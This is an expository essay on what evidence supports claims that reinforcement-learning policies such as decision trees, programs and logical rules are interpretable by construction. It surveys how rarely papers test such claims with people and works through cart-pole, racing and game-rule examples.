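# Evidence standards for claims that a learned policy is interpretable by construction

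## What the claim says and what it would take to support it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to make a series of decisions. At each step the agent observes the *state* of its surroundings, chooses an *action* and receives a number, the *reward*, that scores how things are going. A *policy* is the rule by which the agent chooses: a function π that takes a state s and returns an action π(s). Kohler, Akrour and Preux (2026), in *Limits of reinforcement learning for decision trees in Markov decision processes*, write the aim of training as finding the policy with the largest expected value of

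R(s₀, π(s₀)) + γ R(s₁, π(s₁)) + γ² R(s₂, π(s₂)) + …

Here R is the reward, s₀, s₁ and s₂ are successive states, and γ, a number above 0 and at most 1, sets how much weight later rewards get. Nothing in that sum favours a policy that people can understand.

Most current policies are neural networks, which compute actions using thousands or millions of numerical weights. Topin, Milani and colleagues (2021), in *Iterative Bounding MDPs*, state the usual worry that a policy can't be deployed where safety rules are strict unless human operators can readily inspect it. One response is to produce the policy in a form that people can read, such as a decision tree, a short program, a set of logical rules or a calculation over named concepts. Researchers often call such a policy interpretable by construction, meaning that its form makes it understandable without a separate explanation. The claim matters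 for alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend, because people could check such a policy before relying on it.

### One policy in four forms

Cart-pole, a standard test problem, is small enough to show all of this on one page. A cart runs along a track with a pole hinged to its top, and the agent pushes the cart left or right to keep the pole upright. In Gymnasium's *Cart Pole*, the reference page for a common software version, the state is four numbers: cart position s[0], cart velocity s[1], pole angle s[2] and pole angular velocity s[3]. Action 0 pushes left and action 1 pushes right. Every step earns a reward of 1. The run ends when the pole tips more than 12 degrees, when the cart strays more than 2.4 units from the centre, or at 500 steps, so the top score is 500.

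Shahnazari, Ayyoubzadeh and Keshtparvar (2025), in *BASIL*, used an evolutionary search, which repeatedly varies candidate rules and keeps the better ones, and found a policy that scores 500 with two tests. Positive numbers mean "to the right", angles are in radians, and the policy as a decision tree looks like this:

```
pole angle > -0.02 ?
├─ no:   push left
└─ yes:  angular velocity > -0.30 ?
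         ├─ no:   push left
         └─ yes:  push right
```

In other words, push right unless the pole leans left by more than about one degree or is swinging left at some speed. The same policy as a program:

```
def act(s):
    if s[2] > -0.02 and s[3] > -0.30:
        return 1    # push right
    return 0        # push left
```

As a logical rule it reads: push right if and only if (angle > −0.02) ∧ (angular velocity > −0.30), where ∧ means "and".

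The fourth form is a concept bottleneck, a layer of human-named quantities that all information must pass through before the agent chooses an action. Two concepts are enough here, "not leaning left" and "not swinging left fast". The first stage determines whether each is true, and the second pushes right when both are. If the first stage applies the two thresholds, this is again the same policy. In practice, the input may be a camera image and the first stage a neural network, and then only the part after the network is readable.

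These four versions choose the same action in every state, but the form of a policy can still affect its length considerably. *EVOTER* (2022), which describes another evolutionary method, gives a cart-pole rule made of a single inequality relating the cart's velocity to the pole's angle. This rule is hard to approximate with a decision tree four levels deep, because each test in an ordinary tree compares one variable with one threshold, so the tree needs many tests to follow a slanted boundary in steps. A policy written as a program can also be long. *Multimodal LLM-assisted Evolutionary Search for Programmatic Control Policies* (2025) includes a pole-balancing program that predicts the pole's angle a moment ahead, adds up five weighted terms and then applies overrides for imminent falls. The program is written in commented Python, but a reader would need a calculator to work out what it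 does in a given state.

### Built in, or explained afterwards

The alternative to a readable policy is a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces afterwards to account for the policy's behaviour. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) describes such an explanation as a second model that should replicate most of what a black box does. A black box is a function that is too complicated for any human to comprehend, or one that its owner keeps secret. Because the second model replicates only most of the black box's behaviour, it can be wrong about the rest. Kohler, Akrour and Preux warn that these approximations may be unfaithful to the underlying computation, and they contrast them with models that are "transparent by construction" because the designer restricted the class of models from the start.

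A decision tree can be interpretable by construction only if it makes the decisions itself, so of two trees that look identical, one could qualify and the other not. Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, extracted a tree from a cart-pole controller to explain the controller, which still makes the decisions. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, also trained a tree to imitate a more complex policy (a step known as distillation), but then used the tree in place of that policy.

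*Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control* (2026) requires a model to be justifiable within its field as well as transparent in form. If a domain expert cannot explain an input's effect to other stakeholders, the designers should remove that effect, even if the model is transparent. No choice of form can guarantee justifiability, because it depends on what the experts know.

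### Lipton's three kinds of transparency

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) objected that many papers "proclaim interpretability axiomatically" and distinguished three notions of transparency. The essay deals mainly with supervised learning, but reinforcement-learning researchers have since adopted its vocabulary.

*Simulatability* means that a person can take the input and the model's parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation that leads to the output. Lipton notes that this could refer to the size of the whole model or to the computation needed for a single output. A full tree with ten levels of tests contains 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 tests, but any one state passes through only ten. A very small neural network for cart-pole, with four inputs, two hidden units and one output, has thirteen parameters. Working out a single push is probably easier with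 the tree, which needs ten comparisons, than with the network, which needs ten multiplications, some additions and a nonlinear function. The whole policy is easier to take in with the network, because thirteen numbers fit on one line and 1,023 tests fill many pages. Lipton concludes that being a linear model, rule list or tree is not enough to make a model interpretable, and that a deep tree may be less transparent than a compact network.

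Trees of that size do occur. Bastani and colleagues (2018) call trees of under 1,000 nodes "relatively small", which is reasonable for their purpose of automated checking, but a person would have trouble holding one in mind. In *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, Vos and Verwer (2024) balanced the pole almost optimally with a tree of four leaves (end points). For a harder version, in which the pole starts by hanging down, they capped the tree at 32 leaves and conceded that the result "might be too large to completely interpret".

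*Decomposability* means that each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. Lipton's example is a tree node that picks out all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150. The two-test pole policy qualifies, since its inputs are an angle and a speed. A two-test tree over camera pixels would be just as easy to simulate but would not be decomposable, because a test such as "pixel 3,041 is brighter than 0.6" has no intuitive explanation. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) reports a survey that measured simulatability and decomposability separately. The survey tested simulatability by asking participants about a formula's output, and decomposability by asking how the formula behaves as one variable moves through an interval. There was no prescribed protocol for measuring either.

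*Algorithmic transparency* concerns the training method. One can prove that training converges to a unique solution for a linear model, but generally not for a deep network. Many readable policies do badly on this criterion. Vos and Verwer say that their tree-fitting procedure does not guarantee an improvement at every step. Kohler, Akrour and Preux built a grid world of four cells in which a tree with a single test is optimal, and tried to learn that tree directly with Q-learning, a standard algorithm. It succeeded in about 3 percent of runs, compared with 50 percent when learning an ordinary policy for the same grid.

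The meaning of "algorithmic transparency" has also shifted. Topin and colleagues treat software's ability to verify trees as the relevant kind of algorithmic transparency, and *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) applies the term to models whose path from input to output is open to scrutiny. Both properties are useful, but they belong to the finished model, so a paper can now credit a tree with algorithmic transparency even if nobody could have predicted what its training would produce.

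### Three levels of evaluation

Lipton asks authors to settle on a definition of interpretability. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) ask what kind of test should follow and distinguish three levels of testing.

*Application-grounded* evaluation puts real users on a real task. For the pole policy, control engineers might decide whether to install it on a machine while experimenters record which defects the engineers catch. *Human-grounded* evaluation also uses people, but gives them a simpler task that lay participants can do. In forward simulation, for example, participants see the policy and a state and name the action the policy will take. In counterfactual simulation, they also see the action and say what must change for the policy to choose differently. *Functionally-grounded* evaluation uses a computed quantity, such as the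 number of tests in a tree, instead of people.

Doshi-Velez and Kim consider evaluation without human subjects most appropriate for classes of model that someone has already validated, for example through experiments with people. The count of two tests in the tree is therefore evidence about readers only if someone has shown that readers cope better with fewer tests. Doshi-Velez and Kim describe much existing practice as resting on "you'll know it when you see it", and grant that human judgement is the right place to start. But intuition cannot settle whether all trees are equally interpretable, or whether every application needs the same thing. They say that authors should match their claim to the type of evaluation.

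### Four claims inside one

Shahnazari and colleagues write that ordered lists of tests on state variables ensure "full interpretability". A sentence like that bundles together at least four claims:

1. The policy shown is the policy that acts.
2. Its symbols mean what their names say.
3. A reader can predict its actions.
4. A reader can find what is wrong with it.

Any one of them can fail while the other three hold, as four invented mishaps with the pole will show.

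The policy shown to readers must match the policy that controls the system, so π_shown(s) must equal π_acting(s) in every state that can arise. A high average rate of agreement is not enough, because the two can still differ in the rare states that matter. Suppose a laboratory trains a neural network, distils it into the two-test tree, publishes the tree and installs the network on the cart. The tree and network agree in 98 states out of 100, but in the other two the pole is falling fast and the network pushes the wrong way. Everyone who reads the tree approves of it, yet the pole drops. Checking for a match requires access to the running system but no human readers. This check comes first, because if the policies differ, readers are learning about the wrong one.

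Suppose the printed policy is exactly the one in use, in bottleneck form, with a camera as its input. Suppose also that during training the pole leaned left mostly when the cart was near the left end of the track. The network therefore learned a value for "leaning left" that also rises near the left end when the pole is upright (researchers call such extra information leakage). The rule is printed correctly, but its key term, "leaning left", is wrong. Decomposability comes close to this claim, but an intuitive name can still be false, so the evidence has to compare the concept's value with the thing it names. A description in words can also be inaccurate when the policy has no learned concepts. Shahnazari and colleagues' English gloss of their two-test policy describes the pole's angular velocity as "positive", but the printed threshold of −0.30 also admits a pole that is swinging slowly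 to the left.

Prediction fails more simply, as when an operator given a state, one minute and a tree of 900 accurate, correctly named tests picks the right push barely more often than chance. Testing this property, called simulatability, requires human participants. It also matters whether they read the tree itself or a description of it. Vos and Verwer translate the four paths of their small cart-pole tree into English, but taken literally, their sentences all amount to pushing toward the side on which the pole leans. They omit the direction of swing, which the tree tests, so a reader who learned the policy from them could mispredict the tree.

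The last mishap can happen with the two-test policy unchanged. An engineer reads the policy, predicts every push correctly and approves it for a machine that runs all day. The benchmark stops at step 500, but at step 700 the cart rolls off the end of its track. The engineer understood the whole policy, which failed because neither of its tests involves the cart's position. The 2017 study by Bastani and colleagues reflects this difference between understanding a policy and the policy being adequate. Its questions about which action a cart-pole tree takes are separate from those about whether the tree satisfies a given property.

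A readable policy may help a machine look for faults more than it helps a person do so. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama trained a tree for a toy version of the video game Pong, in which the player must never let the ball past the paddle. They wrote that requirement, the motion of the ball and the tree's choices as linear inequalities, and used a solver to search for a starting position from which the tree would lose. The solver found one, and the researchers fixed the problem by making the paddle slightly longer. The tree's simple structure made the search feasible, which is an advantage over a network. But the solver could look only for the failure that its users had thought to specify.

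## How often papers test their interpretability claims

Two of the four claims are about people, namely that a reader can predict the policy's actions and that a reader can find its faults. A simple way to gauge the evidence for these claims is to count how many papers report testing their method with people. Several research groups have done so, with results ranging from no papers to about one in three. Much of this variation comes from differences in what the groups counted.

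### The 0.7 percent figure

The largest count covers explainable AI, the broad field that tries to make AI systems understandable through readable models or post-hoc explanations. For *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025), Suh, Hurley and colleagues worked with a professional librarian to design searches of Scopus, a database of published papers and preprints. One search returned 18,254 papers on explainable AI. A narrower version, which also required terms such as "human feedback" or "user interview", returned 253. Three people checked whether each of these 253 papers tested its method in a human experiment. They excluded 16 as off topic and found that 128 had run such a test, which is 0.7 percent of the 18,254.

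Nobody scored the 18,001 papers that the narrower search left out, so the figure depends on the search terms. A paper's title or abstract had to contain "human", "user" or a close variant, closely followed by "test", "trial", "feedback", "interview" or a form of "experiment", "evaluate" or "validate". The search did not count "user study", a standard name for this kind of experiment, or "participants", "survey" or "questionnaire". It therefore missed papers whose abstracts used only those terms, and papers that described the experiment only in the body. The true number of tested papers is at least 128 and probably much higher.

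Suh and colleagues point out that even a tenfold error of this kind would raise the rate to only 7 percent, but the error could be larger. Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, started from a smaller and more uniform set. They collected 606 papers published between 2014 and 2020 at twelve leading computer-science conferences, and kept the 312 that introduced an explanation method. About one in five of those had evaluated the method with users, nearly thirty times the rate Suh and colleagues found.

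Search terms probably explain only part of the gap. Every paper in the set of 312 proposed something new, whereas any paper with "XAI" (explainable AI) in its abstract could enter the set of 18,254. Some of those may have only applied an established method to, say, crop yields, with no new claim to test.

Nauta and colleagues also found that one paper in three relied only on anecdotal evidence, meaning a few examples that look reasonable and that the researchers may have picked for that reason. Since one in five involved users, a little under half went beyond examples without involving users.

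Suh and colleagues' figure for the papers they scored is more reliable. Of the 237 on-topic papers, 128 (54 percent) included a human experiment. The other 109 did not, though all used terms such as "user evaluation" or "human feedback" in the title or abstract. In some cases the wording was legitimate, since "human feedback" can describe training data, and some researchers had compared a model's output with labels that people supplied earlier.

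The 128 also vary in quality. Thirteen did not give the number of participants, and some others relied on two or three experts. Many asked participants little more than whether they found the method explainable, or compared it with a plainly worse baseline, such as an explanation with grammatical errors.

These findings are not specific to policies. The broad search matched "interpretable" only within a word or so of "AI", "machine learning" or an abbreviation of them. Its 18,254 results would therefore not include a paper that used the phrase "interpretable policies" or "interpretable reinforcement learning" but never mentioned XAI.

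### Counts closer to reinforcement learning

*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) examined 238 papers, with a 2024 cutoff, and found that 55 of them (23 percent) included a user study. The same number compared their method's explanations with those of another explainable method. Readable policies are the most common way of explaining a policy in the survey, with 88 works. Of these, 54 learn a readable policy directly and 34 imitate an opaque one. The 23 percent figure covers both these works and many post-hoc methods, so the rate for readable policies alone could be much higher or lower.

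An earlier, much smaller review had a similar result. *Explainable AI and Reinforcement Learning* (Wells and Bednarz, 2021) cut 520 search results to 20 by removing duplicates and irrelevant papers, then added five found through citations. Seventeen of the 25 papers had no user testing. The other eight make up 32 percent, but with so few papers the difference from 23 percent means little. The search terms included "explainable", "black box" and "visual analytics" but not "interpretable", which favours tools for inspecting opaque agents over agents that are interpretable by construction.

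The rate is similar for counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have to change for a model's output to change. *Towards Unifying Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2024) cites a survey in which 21 percent of 100 studies included a user evaluation, and only 7 percent used one to compare algorithms. For papers that propose a method, a fair estimate of the rate seems to be between a fifth and a third, which is low but far above 0.7 percent.

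A user study can also be weak evidence that an explanation works. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, complain that researchers commonly ask participants for opinions, such as how well they understood or how much they liked an explanation, and then call the explanation a success without testing it on its intended task or audience. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025), which reports a study with 100 participants, likewise notes that few papers, though a growing number, include objective questions for users.

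A user study gives evidence that people can predict the pole policy only if participants correctly name the push it will make in a given state. A rating of "very easy to understand" is an opinion. A count of user studies includes both kinds, so the share of papers with evidence for the third or fourth claim must be smaller than the share with a user study.

### The argument that readable policies need no test

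One reason Suh and colleagues gave papers a score of 0 was the claim that a method was explainable by design and so did not require human experiments. More often, they found, this argument was implicit, and researchers treated a method as obviously intuitive because its explanations were short or in natural language. Suh and colleagues compare this to sending a signal without confirming that anyone received it, and they note that even a short text in a reader's own language can be confusing.

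The by-design argument has some merit. Nauta and colleagues write f for a model and e for the method that explains it, and observe that e = f for an intrinsically interpretable model. This supports the first of the four claims, that the policy shown is the policy that acts, provided that someone deploys the printed tree.

It does not help establish the other three. The equation e = f holds for a tree with a thousand tests as well as for a tree with two, and it would hold for a neural network if somebody printed every weight. The equation establishes that readers have the right object in front of them, but not that they can use it.

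The exemption also appears in the literature on evaluation. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying VXAI*, reviewed 362 publications on computed measures of explanation quality and sorted the measures into 41 groups. They excluded directly interpretable models from the review, although they say many of the measures would apply to such models.

Temporal logic is a language for stating what must happen over time, for example that a robot must always avoid an obstacle and eventually reach a goal. Researchers often call its formulas interpretable because each has an exact meaning.

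In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) searched the Web of Science database for papers that combined "temporal logic" with "interpretable", "explainable" or "transparency". Of 38 results from 2012 to 2022, 25 claimed that people could interpret the formulas. None of these had tested the formulas on anyone other than its own authors. Three cited social science research to support the claim, but none incorporated that research into its method. When Siu and colleagues tested formulas on other people, participants judged them correctly less than half the time.

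The sample is small and comes from one query, and "none of 25" is compatible with a true rate of several percent. This count is still the most directly relevant to claims of interpretability by construction, because the claims in these papers rested mainly on the form of the output.

A better defence of untested papers is that they can rely on earlier experiments, as Doshi-Velez and Kim allow. User studies of classifiers have found decision trees easier to understand than models built from equations. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) cites several of these studies and notes that a new one requires time, a sufficient variety of participants, and ethical review. On this view, researchers with a faster way of learning trees could rely on the older results and focus on the algorithm.

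However, evidence borrowed from other studies applies to fewer cases than it seems to. Kohler and colleagues note that people judge models of the same kind to be more or less interpretable depending on their size, so a study of small trees does not show that large ones are interpretable. The borrowed studies also concern classifiers, which make one decision at a time, whereas a reader of the pole policy may need to follow hundreds of pushes, each of which changes the state that determines the next.

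Nauta and colleagues also report objections that the results of user studies are hard to replicate and that participants may prefer a simple explanation to one that reflects the model more accurately. The second objection is weaker for a readable policy, because simplifying the explanation would also change what the agent does. Unbiased and representative participants are generally hard to find, but Suh and colleagues reply that the standard datasets for measuring accuracy are also biased and unrepresentative, and researchers use them anyway.

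### What researchers measure when they test on nobody

Kohler and colleagues make three criticisms of how reinforcement-learning papers support their claims without human readers.

Some papers claim that a policy is interpretable without measuring its interpretability. In 2022 Mansour, Moshkovitz and Rudin showed that every maze in a certain family has an optimal policy in the form of a small oblique decision tree. They concluded that interpretability and performance need not conflict in mazes, because the policy was a tree and not a neural network. Kohler and colleagues ask how anyone can be sure that such trees are interpretable.

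The question matters because the same user studies that favour ordinary trees found oblique ones harder to understand. Each test in an oblique tree compares a weighted sum of variables with a threshold. For the pole, a test might be "0.7 × angle + 0.2 × angular velocity > 0.1", which a reader has to calculate.

Other papers count nodes and treat smaller trees as more interpretable. Kohler and colleagues name three methods. VIPER (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) is a distillation method, CUSTARD (Topin and colleagues) trains a tree through a modified decision problem, and SYMPOL (Marton and colleagues, 2025) optimises the tree directly.

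The objection to node count as a general measure of interpretability is Lipton's point that a single action involves only one path through the tree. Two trees with 31 tests each have the same node count, but a perfectly balanced one reaches every action after five tests, while some actions in a single long chain take 31. Node count is still a sensible measure of how much there is to read in total.

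The remaining criticism concerns comparisons between different kinds of policy. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama argued for trees partly because software could verify them faster than it could verify networks. But verifying trees and verifying networks require different programs, so a difference in running time may reflect the programs as much as the policies.

Kohler and colleagues make a similar complaint about INSIGHT, a 2024 system from Luo and colleagues that combines neural and symbolic parts. Its developers compared how fast a network and a set of logical rules produce an action, taking the rules from NUDGE, an earlier system by Delfosse and colleagues. A network can run as a few large array operations, possibly on a graphics processor, while a rule set may run one step at a time. The timings then partly measure how well each program suits the hardware, which doesn't affect how easily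 a person can follow the policy on paper.

Kohler and colleagues give examples of these faults but do not say how common each one is. Counting path lengths or running both policies in the same plain code would partly address two of the three criticisms, so those two do not rule out stand-in measures. Even a well-made stand-in measure would not test whether the meanings of a policy's concepts match their names.

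### Twelve works compared

The table below compares twelve works on the four claims. Besides the methods already named, it includes a 2019 method by Silva and colleagues, which trains a smooth version of a decision tree and then converts it to an ordinary one, and LEAPS, a 2021 system by Trivedi and colleagues that searches for programs in a small purpose-built language. In the 2025 study of multimodal evolutionary search, whose pole-balancing program appeared in the previous section, a language model writes the policies as code. The two-test pole policy comes from *BASIL*.

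Two works produce equations. Hein, Udluft and Runkler evolved formulas in 2019, and Ault, Hanna and Sharon learned a traffic-light controller in 2020. The last work is SCoBots, a concept-bottleneck system from Delfosse and colleagues.

Quoted claims come from titles, except that *BASIL*'s comes from its text. The evidence is mostly as Saulières and Kohler and colleagues describe it.

| Work | Claim | Evidence | Which of the four claims it bears on |
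|---|---|---|---|
| VIPER (tree) | "Verifiable Reinforcement Learning" | Node counts; verification time; a solver's search for losing positions | Finding faults, by software |
| CUSTARD (tree) | "Learning interpretable policies" | Node counts | Prediction, by proxy |
| SYMPOL (tree) | "Mitigating information loss in tree-based reinforcement learning" | Node counts; use in detecting misaligned behaviour | Prediction, by proxy; finding faults |
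| Mansour and colleagues (oblique tree) | "No accuracy-interpretability tradeoff" in mazes | Demonstration that a small tree exists | None directly |
| Silva and colleagues (tree) | Trees more interpretable than a network | User study | Prediction |
| LEAPS (program) | "Interpretable and generalizable policies" | Users analysed and edited programs to raise the reward | Finding faults |
| Multimodal evolutionary search (program by a language model) | "Programmatic control policies" | Printed program with comments | None directly |
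| *BASIL* (rules) | "Full interpretability" | Printed rules | None directly |
| INSIGHT (neural and symbolic) | "Neuro-symbolic reinforcement learning with textual explanations" | Speed of choosing an action | Prediction, by proxy |
| Hein and colleagues (equation) | "Generating interpretable reinforcement learning policies" | Weighted count of operations | Prediction, by proxy |
| Ault and colleagues (equation) | "An interpretable traffic signal control policy" | Restriction on the shape of the function | Prediction, by assumption |
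| SCoBots (concepts) | "Interpretable concept bottlenecks to align reinforcement learning agents" | Discovery of a misaligned Pong agent | Finding faults |

Twelve hand-picked works cannot yield a rate, but they do show how the evidence varies with the form of the policy.

Papers often report the size of trees, probably because size is easy to measure, but it can make a method look better than it is. Saulières describes an oblique tree that Dai and colleagues distilled from a neural network, with only 1.1 percent as many parameters as the network. If the network had a million parameters, the tree would still have 11,000 to read. VIPER's title is the most modest of the group and the best matched to its evidence, because it claims that software can verify the policy, and its developers did verify one.

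Papers assess equations in a similar way. Hein and colleagues scored each formula by adding up a fixed weight for every operation, with 1 for an addition and 4 for the function tanh. The weights are plausible guesses about what readers find difficult.

Ault and colleagues required the function that ranks traffic signals to be monotonic, so raising one input can move the result in only one direction. A reader can then tell whether a longer queue will raise or lower a signal's priority, but not necessarily which signal will turn green. According to Saulières, Ault and colleagues assumed that such a function is interpretable.

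Programs have the strongest single piece of evidence in the table. In the LEAPS study, people analysed a learned program and edited it so that it earned more reward. They had to find where the program fell short and work out what an edit would do, which takes more understanding than rating its clarity. But the program was in a small language built for the task, so the result may not carry over to a page of general-purpose Python.

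Readers of code written by a language model may also rely on the comments, which do not affect what the code does and can be as inaccurate as any other verbal description.

Some of the most useful evidence about logical rules comes from failures. In a survey, Saulières describes a 2021 method by Ma and colleagues that learns chains of rules, some of which are false, so an expert has to select the usable ones. Saulières also covers Neural Logic Machines, an architecture that solves simple tasks by reasoning over objects and relations but learns rules that Saulières calls uninterpretable. Varma built policies out of logical clauses, but a good policy needed so many clauses that it was no longer readable. All three systems have the form that is supposed to guarantee interpretability, so they are strong evidence against inferring interpretability from form alone.

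The second claim, that symbols represent what they are named after, matters most for the named-concepts family, but the table contains no evidence about it. For many readable policies the question hardly arises, because the simulator supplies the quantities along with their names, so a variable labelled as the pole's angle is that angle. Even for Atari video games, whose screens consist of pixels, Kohler and colleagues used a version that gives the agent a list of objects.

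Saulières includes 20 hierarchical policies, in which a high-level policy chooses among smaller ones, and several of these give each smaller policy a label such as "Get object". In a 2017 system by Andreas, Klein and Levine, the agent follows a readable sequence of such labels, but each label refers to a neural network that learned its own behaviour. The sequence shows a reader which network is in control, but not whether that network's behaviour matches its label.

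## Showing the learned rules as evidence

*BASIL* and several other works print the learned policy as evidence that people can understand it, a practice known as rule display. *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models* (Bashir, Bowling and Lelis, 2023) notes that researchers commonly present specific programmatic policies and claim that they are interpretable. One of its examples is *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Verma, Murali and colleagues, 2018), which argued that interpretability is a qualitative matter that "cannot be easily demonstrated via experiments" and presented a program instead.

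To present a learned policy as evidence, researchers typically train many policies, choose one, simplify it, print it and describe it in English. Any of these steps can make a method's output look more readable than it usually is.

### How a policy reaches the page

Suppose a method produces a readable policy in one run out of ten. The chance of at least one readable policy in n runs is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which is 65 percent for ten runs and 96 percent for thirty. A researcher who prints the clearest result from ten or more runs will therefore usually have a readable policy to show, even though most people who use the method once will not get one.

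Silva, Killian and colleagues (2020) document these steps unusually well in *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning*. They trained smooth trees with 2 to 32 leaves, in which each test blends its two branches, and reported the agents with the highest average reward. They then converted these into ordinary trees by keeping only the most heavily weighted variable in each test. The main text shows pruned versions, and the supplement shows the full ones. In the full cart-pole tree, two tests lead to the same action whatever their result. The full rule list for lunar lander, a spacecraft-landing game, contains many rules that no state can reach.

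Removing such tests and rules doesn't change the agent's behavior, so readers can still tell from the printed policy what the agent will do. But this pruning hides the clutter that training leaves behind, which anyone using the method on a new problem would have to remove.

Converting the policy to an ordinary tree can do more damage. For cart-pole, the average reward barely changed, from 500 to 499.5, but for lunar lander it fell from 97.9 to −88. Silva and colleagues report both figures, but a reader who attributes the higher score to the readable tree would be confusing two different policies.

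Describing the rules in English is the last step, and often the least controlled. Siu and colleagues observe that researchers translate temporal-logic formulas by hand, in an "ad hoc manner", to present them in papers. A translation can also add reasons that aren't in the rules. One of the trees that Silva and colleagues trained flies drones towards wildfires and never sends them south or east. They attribute this to the simulated fires, which always spread from the south-east to the north-west. Readers can confirm the pattern from the tree. The explanation is plausible, but testing it would take another experiment, such as one with fires that spread the other way.

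### A racing program on a concrete state

Verma and colleagues trained programs to drive a car in TORCS, a racing simulator. Their program for the accelerator, in slightly tidier notation, is:

```
if -0.001 < position < 0.001:   target = 0.44
else:                           target = 0.40

accelerator =  3.97 × (target − rpm now)
            +  0.01 × (sum of target − rpm, last five readings)
            + 48.79 × (previous rpm − rpm now)
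```

Here "position" is the car's distance from the centre line and "rpm" is the engine speed on a scale from 0 to 1. The formula is a PID controller, a standard engineering method that responds to the current error, the accumulated error and how fast the error is changing. The original repeats the whole formula for each branch, although only the target differs.

For example, a car at position 0.01 whose last five rpm readings were all 0.42 is outside the narrow central band, so the target is 0.40. The three terms are 3.97 × (−0.02) = −0.0794, 0.01 × (−0.10) = −0.001 and 48.79 × 0 = 0, which add up to about −0.08. If the same car were exactly on the centre line, the target would be 0.44 and the total about +0.08.

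Suppose the engine is speeding up, with four readings of 0.41 followed by one of 0.42. The total is −0.57 off the centre line and −0.41 on it. The rise of 0.01 in engine speed contributes −0.49, about three times the effect of switching targets. These totals alone do not determine what the car does, because the simulator clips the accelerator value to a fixed range that is not part of the program. If the lowest permitted value is 0, the car gets no fuel in either case.

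Verma and colleagues say that the program uses the position sensor to choose a controller and needs only engine speed to calculate the acceleration. This is correct, but it makes the position test sound more important than it may be. According to the simulator's manual, Loiacono, Cardamone and Lanzi (2013), *Simulated Car Racing Championship*, position is 0 on the centre line and 1 or −1 at the edges of the track. On a track ten metres wide, the central band is therefore one centimetre across. A separate program steers the car towards the centre line, so the car may spend some time in the band, but nobody can tell how much without running the programs.

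There is some evidence that the test matters little. On the easier of two training tracks, the best program without an "if" took 61.60 seconds a lap, and the best program overall took 61.56. On the harder track, though, where the search found the program above, the gap was about six seconds in 159. The programs without an "if" also had their own coefficients, so the test may not account for all of that gap. A year later, Verma, Le and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning*, printed a nearly identical program with a band eleven times as wide.

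The search's stated rule for favoring simple programs was to choose the one with fewer "ifs" when two had lap times within a second of each other. By that rule, it should have chosen the program without an "if" for the easier track, but the printed program for that track has one. Perhaps the search never compared the two.

The printed program also doesn't show how much of its structure people supplied. The researchers gave the search a template, or *sketch*, that already specified PID controllers and "if" statements for switching between them. Without the sketch, twelve hours of searching produced no program that could finish the race. Training therefore determined the sensors, the numbers and the condition, but the researchers supplied the structure that makes the program recognisable to an engineer.

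### A logical policy on a concrete state

Delfosse, Dhami and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable and Explainable Logical Policies via Neurally Guided Symbolic Abstraction*, print complete sets of rules from their system, NUDGE. It uses a trained neural network to find promising rules and then learns how much weight to give each one. In GetOut, one of their games, a character has to fetch a key and reach a door while avoiding an enemy. The first printed rule is:

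```
0.574: jump(X) :- closeby(O1,O2), type(O1,agent), type(O2,enemy).
```

The symbol ":-" means "if", and 0.574 is the weight. In words, the whole policy is:

| Weight | Action | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| 0.574 | Jump | An enemy is close by |
| 0.315 | Left | The agent lacks the key, which is to its left |
| 0.296 | Left | The agent has the key, and the door is to its left |
| 0.291 | Right | The agent lacks the key, which is to its right |
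| 0.562 | Right | The agent has the key, and the door is to its right |

Suppose the agent lacks the key, the key is to its right and an enemy is close by. Two rules apply, one for jumping and one for going right. The weights favour jumping, but a reader needs formulas from elsewhere in the paper to turn them into probabilities. If every condition is fully true and only the printed weights count, the agent has about a 43 percent chance of jumping when it chooses between left, right and jump, or 35 percent if it can also stand idle. These figures are rough because the learned policy also gives some weight to rules that are not printed. The system also treats "close by" as a matter of degree, which it calculates with a function that does not appear in the rule.

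Delfosse and colleagues translate the first rule to mean that the agent should jump when the enemy is close, "to avoid the enemy". The rule includes the condition but not the purpose, and "should jump" sounds more certain than a probability of 43 percent.

The rules' weights matter a great deal. In Loot, a game about keys and chests, keeping the learned rules but setting every weight to 1 reduced the average score from 5.66 to 0.51, about the same as for random actions (0.57). An English list of the rules without their weights would describe the successful agent and the failed one equally well.

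The names of the rules are also a form of translation. Delfosse and colleagues say they added names such as "right to key" for clarity. In their game 3Fishes, the agent must eat a smaller fish and dodge a bigger one. Two of the printed rules have exactly the same conditions, that the other fish is bigger and to the agent's left. One is called "down to dodge" and has a weight of 0.445, and the other is called "up to eat" and has a weight of 0.601. Swimming either up or down could be a sensible way to dodge, but "to eat" is the wrong motive when the other fish is bigger. This may be a misprint, but a reader who trusted the name would still misunderstand the rule.

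### What a printed policy establishes

A printed policy shows that a policy of that size exists, but not that it performs well. Verma and colleagues print a cart-pole program with a single condition, but their method averaged only 183 or 143 steps, depending on how it tuned the program's numbers. The version of the task they used counts as solved at 195 steps.

Anyone with a calculator can also check the policy's action in a given state, as with the car above, if everything needed for the calculation is provided. This is an advantage over a large network.

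Displaying a policy is perhaps most useful for suggesting hypotheses that evidence can refute. Readers can see the mistaken name in 3Fishes only because the conditions are printed beside it, and the displayed rules of SCoBots led to the discovery of a misaligned Pong agent.

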